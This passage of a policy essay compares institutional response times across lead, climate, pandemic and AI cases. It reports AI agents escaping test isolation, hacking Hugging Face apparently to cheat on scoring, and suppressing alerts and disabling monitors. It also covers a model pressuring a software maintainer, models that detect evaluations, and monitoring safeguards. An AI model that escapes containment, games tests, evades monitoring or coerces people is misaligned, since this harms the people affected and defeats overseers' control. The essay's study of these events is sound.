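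The dissenters objected that judges could hardly check an agency that was free to act on suspicion, which is a real drawback of a low threshold. But if the companies had won, the EPA might have had to wait for a study like Herbert Needleman's on lead and children's IQ, which appeared in 1979, more than five years after the agency issued its limits. In 1977 Congress endorsed the court's approach by rewording much of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare.

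### The endangerment finding and its repeal

In 1999 campaigners asked the EPA to use this power to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003. It argued that the Act covered only local pollution and that regulation would be unwise even if the Act allowed it, partly because the science was still developing. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four.

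According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), the court found that the Act's definition of an air pollutant plainly included greenhouse gases. It reasoned that Congress in the 1970s might not have foreseen global warming, but had used broad language because new science would otherwise "soon render the Clean Air Act obsolete". The agency could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they did; preferring other policies was not a sufficient reason.

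In December 2009 the EPA issued its *endangerment finding*, a formal judgement that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to this pollution. It set the first standards in 2010, more than ten years after the petition and twenty after the first IPCC report, although the power to set them had existed the whole time. New legislation would still have taken longer. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap national emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

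The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, a little over sixteen years after making it, and repealed the vehicle standards that depended on it. According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency has no authority to set such standards without the finding. Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* that the repeal took effect on 20 April and eliminated the federal standards for all model years since 2012.

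The agency had proposed a scientific argument for the repeal but dropped it from the final rule. It relied on the law instead, and gave three main readings of the Act:

- The Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.
- The agency must ask whether new American vehicles endanger health on their own, and their effect on the climate is too small.
- It must weigh the cost and effectiveness of regulation before finding a danger at all, and regulating these vehicles would be costly and futile.

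The EPA also argued that a question this important needs a clearer instruction from Congress. Kranz and colleagues, who work on environmental law at Harvard, object that the Supreme Court rejected much of the agency's argument in 2007, including the claim about local pollution. In that case, the court treated danger as a scientific question and left costs until the agency designs its standards. Their reading of the case seems right, but the court has since changed members and narrowed the EPA's powers over power plants, so it may decide the question differently now.

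Massachusetts, California and others filed a challenge in March. Chemnick (2026), *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, reports that environmental and health groups filed a separate suit in June over the procedure the agency had followed. The main challenge was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones (2026), *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*.

The legal basis of the repeal matters more for future delays than the loss of the present standards. A later administration could have reversed a change in the agency's scientific judgement on its own, but if the courts accept that the Act does not cover global pollution, it will need a new law from Congress. Congress has not passed one in the decades since scientists established the danger.

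### What a health emergency can compel

WHO's main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after SARS. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might be an international emergency. WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them within 24 hours. An expert committee then advises the director-general, who decides whether to declare an emergency.

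The declaration compels very little. It lets WHO issue temporary recommendations on, for example, testing and travel, but the regulations define these as non-binding advice. WHO can't order a country to close its borders, open them, admit investigators or share a virus sample. A country that goes beyond the advice and seriously disrupts travel or trade must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours, and many failed to do so in 2020. There are no penalties. Governments were therefore free to ignore the declaration of 30 January 2020, and many ignored it for most of February.

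Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". WHO can declare one when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, without waiting for either to happen. The amendments also require each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations, and they set up a committee to help countries comply. WHO's recommendations to countries are still only advice. In January 2020, WHO's experts suggested adding a level below a full emergency, which might have let them warn governments a week earlier, but the amendments do not include one.

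The amendments took effect quickly because changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. Governments adopted these amendments in June 2024, and they were in force less than sixteen months later, except in the United States, which had rejected them.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement has no such rule. WHO members adopted it on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it, and none can sign it until governments agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies make from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO about a fifth of the vaccines, tests and drugs they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

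The disagreement dates back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of avian flu to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. It took four years to negotiate a compromise, which covers only influenza. In the present talks, the African countries want pathogen samples and data to stay with national or regional bodies, and companies to sign a contract before they get access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union's proposal differs on where data would be held and when companies' obligations would begin (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

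Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after a September session, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November, governments reaffirmed the new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

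The pandemic negotiators made their whole agreement depend on settling its hardest question first, whereas the ozone negotiators had opened their convention for signature at once and left theirs for later. Poorer countries had a good reason to insist on this, because they would lose much of their bargaining power if the agreement took effect before anyone had promised them vaccines. But if a new virus starts spreading this winter, only the regulations will apply.

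### Which preparations save time?

The evidence for a shorter delay is clearest for default rules. The ozone adjustments took effect 9 to 19 months sooner than amendments agreed at the same meetings, and the health regulations changed while the pandemic agreement was still pending. A low threshold for action probably saved more time for lead, but that estimate relies on a guess about what the EPA would have done if it had lost in court.

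An expert body is useful mainly when somebody has to act on its reports. The ozone panels and the IPCC both produced thorough assessments, but only the parties to the ozone treaty had a procedure for turning those findings into tighter limits within a year. A deadline seems to help governments that already want an agreement. Negotiators met their deadlines for Montreal and Kyoto, but not the one for the pandemic annex.

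None of these features forces an unwilling government to act. The EPA did not use its power over lead for three years, or its power over greenhouse gases for much longer. In both cases outsiders had to sue. The right to sue over inaction may therefore be as important as the power itself, although lawsuits are slow and a small majority of judges can decide the result.

An industry can also gain influence over the body that holds the legal power. In December 1981 the head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, reportedly told a small refining company that she would not penalise it for exceeding the lead limits, which the agency was considering relaxing. Public protest and the new survey of Americans' blood lead helped to reverse that plan, and in 1982 the agency tightened the limits. The ozone treaty's exemptions have been open to similar influence. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using methyl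 bromide, a farm pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. That year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of what it had used in 1991, after growers argued that they had no affordable substitute. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, and may have been needed to keep American farmers from fighting the ban altogether.

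## How quickly have institutions responded to evidence about AI?

In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert that exposed the problem. Independent investigators arrived ten days later, and California sued within four months. These responses look very fast compared with the years governments took to restrict cigarettes and greenhouse gases, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks before they stopped the tests, and most of the outside responses have been investigations or requests for information.

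### The signs before the attack

The systems were *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI gave the dates when its staff noticed that the isolation was failing.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied software to the tests. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into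 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's response lag depends on the starting date. It was less than a day from the alert of 19 July, 14 days from the discovery of 5 July, 22 days from the June alert and about 54 days from the first observation in May. The May date is probably too early, because one agent's odd behaviour was weak evidence of what hundreds would do later. The 5 July date is easier to defend, because staff then knew that agents had seized control of a company system. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

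Poor communication was part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July discovery did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Decision-makers can be unaware of what their colleagues know even in a company with only a few thousand employees and the technical means to share information.

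### Investigators, states and the European Union

Outsiders could respond only once they knew what had happened, so the fairest starting date for them is OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Actor | Response | Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Investigation at OpenAI begins | 29 July | 8 |
| Coalition of 15 US states | Letter to OpenAI | 4 August | 14 |
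| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training announced | 18 August | 28 |
| Alabama | Subpoena announced | 24 August | 34 |
| Independent researchers | Findings published | 26 August | 36 |
| European Commission | Requests for information reported | 14 October | 85 |
| California | Lawsuit filed | 16 November | 118 |

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It seems the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

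The researchers could work this quickly because OpenAI invited them in, but OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope, so they could not investigate why staff had let the tests continue in June. The researchers also acknowledged worrying about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

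The American states used powers they already had. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI the coalition's letter two weeks after the disclosure. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena (a legal demand for information) before the end of August.

California went further and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state called OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI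 replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The lawsuit came quickly, but it doesn't require OpenAI to change anything unless the state wins an order or the company settles.

The European Union's AI Act had already become law in 2024. It allowed the Commission's AI Office to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office questioned OpenAI about the attack and Anthropic about an incident in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

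Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Lawyers dispute this, so the Commission may face an argument like the one over whether the US Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases.

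### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had never before paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

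According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the causes included both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's policy had already committed it to pausing development at that level. The policy was a private counterpart to standing authority, since managers had agreed on the response before they had the evidence.

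It is hard to tell which cause mattered more. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But if the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the critical level. That would suggest that the attack played a large part. Seetharaman reports for Reuters that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began.

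The new safeguards included monitoring the models' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models. Staff were now expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. In June, they had investigated an alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet in a separate incident. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system would have saved little time in July, when the delay came before anyone gave the order. The 30-minute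 rule addresses that delay more directly, if the monitoring works.

### The British test

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

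The institute and Anthropic published their analyses in October, about three months later. A detailed public account of the Hugging Face attack had taken roughly half as long. But the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, includes evidence that a faster report might have lacked. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said attacking would be harmful when asked separately.

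Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have reduced the problem, or the newer models may behave better when they suspect a test. Until researchers can distinguish between these explanations, the replays cannot establish that the hazard has declined.

### Nineteen days of export controls

The US government had already restricted two AI models before either incident. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone the same day.

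The reported trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report describing one, and the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis for the order is a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They did not have to write a public rule or ask Congress for a new power. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies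 had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The government relaxed the order almost as quickly. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 1 July Anthropic restored general access to Fable. As relations improved, and perhaps in return, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) also describes plans for a common industry scale for jailbreak severity.

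This episode is strong evidence that the government can use an existing power to impose a binding restriction quickly, but weak evidence that it responds well to danger. At the time, officials published neither the order nor their reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was serious or a false alarm. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and questioned its legality. The concern was also about who could use the models, and export law is poorly suited to controlling what a company's agents do during its own tests.

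New rules designed for AI have come more slowly. A presidential order in June called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Work on it began before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot simply count as a response to that attack. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but Congress has not passed it.

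### How much time did the pauses buy?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, so in one sense there was no response lag.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then estimated the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. In its model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Part of the reason is probably that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay and other companies can keep working.

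Anthropic's delay was an early response, but a very small one if a necessary safeguard were going to be ready six months too late. Closing that gap would take between 60 and 90 such delays, assuming each gained two to three days and the gains added up.

The estimate leaves out what Anthropic might achieve in the six weeks. Finding one serious flaw before training could be worth much more than three days. A delay might also show competitors and governments that a leading company can slow down without serious harm to itself. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody can measure them yet, and neither changes how soon other companies could develop the same capabilities.

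The same distinction applies to the responses to the Hugging Face attack. The states' letter came within two weeks and placed little burden on OpenAI. The company's own measures were a larger burden because they used computing power and delayed research, but it chose them itself and could relax them. None of the outside responses in the table was a new binding rule.

### Was the attack an effective warning shot?

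A *warning shot* is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people of a larger danger. OpenAI and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) both used the term for the Hugging Face attack. Like other sudden disasters, such an incident can attract attention without leading to useful action. Seven conditions seem likely to affect whether useful action follows.

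| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Early enough to prevent the larger danger | Unknown |
| Makes a strong impression | Partly |
| Happens suddenly | Yes |
| Surprises people | Mostly |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes |
| Turns people against faster AI development | Partly |
| A suitable response is ready | Partly |

The Hugging Face attack was sudden, and its cause was unusually clear because OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. It also surprised people who follow AI closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. But METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. If such incidents gradually get worse, people may get used to them, and no single one may shock them.

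The attack probably made a weaker impression on the general public. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Stolen passwords and compromised servers are also familiar news, even when an AI system is responsible.

That familiarity could lead officials to treat the attack as an ordinary security failure. Better isolation and monitoring would help, but Axios reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. As happened after the Bayway deaths, officials might then fix the failure they have just seen and neglect the larger problem, which here is the agents' tendency to cheat.

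Reactions to AI development itself were mixed. Anthropic endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no sign of support from the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. OpenAI slowed some of its work, but it also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Using AI this way may be the only defence fast enough to work, but it also gives companies a reason to respond to a dangerous AI system by building a more capable one.

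These conditions are a reasonable checklist that fits the early results, but they have not been tested as a theory. The company with the clearest evidence and the most direct control changed its practices within weeks, while legislators, who needed public pressure and an agreed remedy, had not passed a new law by early December.

### What is still too recent to judge

Early signs about OpenAI's August safeguards are discouraging. A research model reached the internet again in September. In October, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These events could mean that the safeguards were inadequate, or that the company had become better at noticing and disclosing failures. A fall in reported incidents would be just as hard to interpret, because agents might have become better at hiding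 them.

The European Commission has not said whether it will open formal investigations, and no court has ruled on California's claims. It is too early to conclude that the attack will produce no new law. Even the two conventions after Chernobyl took five months, and in early December less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's four-month doubling time, the length of task that leading models can complete would have more than doubled in that period.

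## Should AI safety strategy wait for evidence about alignment?

The outside responses to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 all came after the attack. Institutions that follow a waiting strategy deliberately accept this order, putting off costly measures until the evidence is in. Waiting is often the right way to deal with an uncertain danger, though it may sound reckless after the histories of lead and tobacco. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They kept measuring its path until they could rule out a collision, and nobody had to pay for a mission to deflect it.

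The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this asteroid example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, because its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. If they are right, a government that restricts AI now may be making a sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen.

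### The value of keeping options open

The standard economic argument for waiting comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop land when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about its effects. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a simple two-period version.

Suppose that damming a valley now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, there is a 70 per cent chance that the dam brings a further gain of 60, and a 30 per cent chance that it causes a loss of 100 because the valley contained something valuable. People will find out which when the second period begins.

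| Choice | Expected gain, ignoring what people will learn | Expected gain, allowing for what people will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 42 − 30 = 22 | 22 |
| Wait | 42 − 30 = 12 | 42 |

Someone who ignores the coming information would build now, while someone who expects it would wait and build only if the news was good. Taking the information into account raises the value of waiting by 30, and economists call this difference the *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In this model, building now is right only if the early gain is larger than the possible loss multiplied by its probability, which is 30 here, so an early gain of 40 would justify building at once.

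The same reasoning can support waiting before making rules. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that such policies impose costs that nobody can recover, such as the filters that power stations have to install. In Pindyck's basic model, society can pay once to end the emissions of a pollutant, and the harm from each unit of the pollutant changes unpredictably over time. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits gives a level of harm at which to act. Uncertainty multiplies that level by *γ*/(*γ* − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

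*γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²)

where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *σ* measures how much the harm varies from year to year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and a *σ* of 20 per cent, *γ* is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary calculation requires.

Rules on AI would also cause irreversible losses. A company might abandon a line of research, and a medicine that AI could have helped find would come too late for some patients. A rule can also outlast its purpose, because officials and the companies that have adapted to it may want to keep it.

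### Rules that miss the problem

An early rule may also cover the wrong thing. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI and asked a group of academics for advice. By the time they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the technology had changed. Developers had been improving their models mainly by using more computing power to train them. Now they were also using more to run them, and they needed less to build a model of a given quality. A rule that covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation could therefore have missed some of the systems it was meant for.

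A badly aimed rule can also increase other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They also think a free country should not limit what people do on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore gain little time unless governments kept extending them, perhaps to every new release.

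They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, for example by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments have done too little of this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary business practice to catch misaligned systems early. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is plausible when a system has only the access people chose to give it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to access the internet, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the first alert.

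The two sides also disagree about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, as companies reorganise their work around it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that makes such forecasts irrelevant. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for companies to adopt it. An AI system that acts against its users' wishes presumably wouldn't have to wait either, so slow adoption protects less against misalignment than against sudden unemployment.

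### Harm that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports postponing whichever action is harder to reverse. In their example, developing the land was harder to reverse than protecting it, so the cautious choice was to protect it. Applied to AI, the argument could equally support delaying a powerful system until people know more about it.

Pindyck's model includes both the unrecoverable costs of a policy, which are a reason to delay it, and permanent damage, which is a reason to hurry. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a pollutant that never leaves the air justifies action at half the level of harm required for one that decays by 4 per cent a year. With the numbers used above, this halving exactly cancels the effect of uncertainty. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the costs of policy often have the larger effect in such models. But in Pindyck's basic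 model the harm changes gradually and society can always stop adding to it later, which might not be possible after losing control of an AI system.

Governments have reversed some technology rules and kept others. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software, and courts and later administrations removed most of those limits. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 19 days. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the surveillance powers the US government acquired after terrorists began using dynamite continued to expand.

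A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues describe how engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control to 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and fixing them was very expensive by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

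These examples support choosing reversible measures, both when regulating AI and when releasing it. A law can have an expiry date. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it brings information, a condition Fisher (1997) makes explicit in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Biologists can study the plants in a valley without anyone building a dam, so waiting works well there. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but a few exploratory wells may be enough.

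Alignment research falls between these cases. Researchers can learn a great deal from existing models, but some flaws may appear only in more capable ones, so a complete halt would prevent some of the learning. This is a good reason to build a few advanced systems under tight control, but a much weaker reason to release them quickly. The comparison with the asteroid fails here because AI companies learn about the hazard partly by making their systems more powerful, whereas measuring YR4 did not bring it closer. Astronomers also knew the date on which YR4 might hit, while nobody knows how much time is left with AI.

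### Who produces the evidence?

The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

One partial solution is to adopt rules that produce evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern the processes they follow. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt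 process rules sooner, because these help reduce the uncertainty.

They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, having outsiders assess risks, and protecting employees who report violations. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. This distinction also answers part of the objection about computing power. A badly chosen threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if the rule only requires companies to register large models, but it could be very expensive if the rule bans them.

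Without such rules, companies have reasons not to look for problems or write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help somebody sue the company. They also describe Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure.

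Casper and colleagues go further and argue that demands for strong evidence have often been a delaying tactic. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. They compare both with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the Californian bill in strikingly similar words. But the similarity proves little by itself, because a critic of the 1976 swine flu programme could have used the same words and been right.

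Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which 17 researchers wanted risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They found that five of the 17 had business interests that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about these interests, but they do not show that the argument was wrong. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor support much the same measures. So people who disagree sharply about AI catastrophe agree on many of the next steps, though according to Narayanan and Kapoor the US government had taken none of them by May 2026.

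The California report also uses the history of tobacco and oil to argue for disclosure. In the 1960s South Dakota considered putting a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, but cigarette companies lobbied for a single mild sentence, and weaker federal rules overrode stronger state ones. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate change, six months after an engineer had told the institute's own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The report concludes that governments should require companies to share what they know and have outsiders check it.

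That conclusion seems right, but leaded petrol is better evidence for it than tobacco or oil. It is a closer parallel because the industry controlled the research. By contrast, independent scientists had already published the main findings on smoking and climate, so forcing companies to open their files would have done more to weaken their public denials than to add to knowledge.

AI companies show little sign so far of overwhelming officials with favourable studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while those from universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research. However, citation counts cannot show what companies know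 and leave out.

### Commitments made in advance

People who disagree about whether a danger is real can still agree in advance on what to do if a particular test detects it. Their agreement must specify the test, the result that counts as a warning, and the action that must follow. They can then put off a burdensome measure until there is evidence, and avoid the months of argument that usually follow that evidence.

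Several AI companies have adopted policies of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February the company said its next model might well need them. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This decision reversed the burden of proof Robert Kehoe had set for leaded petrol, at least for this one danger.

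Google set an alert threshold below the level of cyberattack ability it considered critical, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025. The margin between the two levels may need to be large. If safeguards take six months to prepare and the ability doubles every four months, it will grow 2.8-fold in that time, so the alert would have to come at about a third of the critical level.

A commitment to act on a test result is only as useful as the test is accurate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned, and that a test catches 60 per cent of misaligned models but wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 20 to 10 per cent. But if misaligned models recognise half of the tests they would otherwise fail, and behave well in those, a pass lowers it only to 16 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues reported in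 2025 that models could often detect when they were being evaluated. With a test this weak, a rule to stop if the model fails gives little protection. Requiring the developer to show by other means that the model is safe would give more, but it would also block some harmless systems.

It also matters who decides that a company must act. Kehoe and DuPont both made promises that left the company to judge the evidence, and only DuPont kept its promise. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is more encouraging, although its policy was probably not the only cause. A company can still rewrite its own policy, especially if a competitor has none. A law could prevent that by fixing the threshold and giving the decision to an outside body.

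### Waiting for a warning shot

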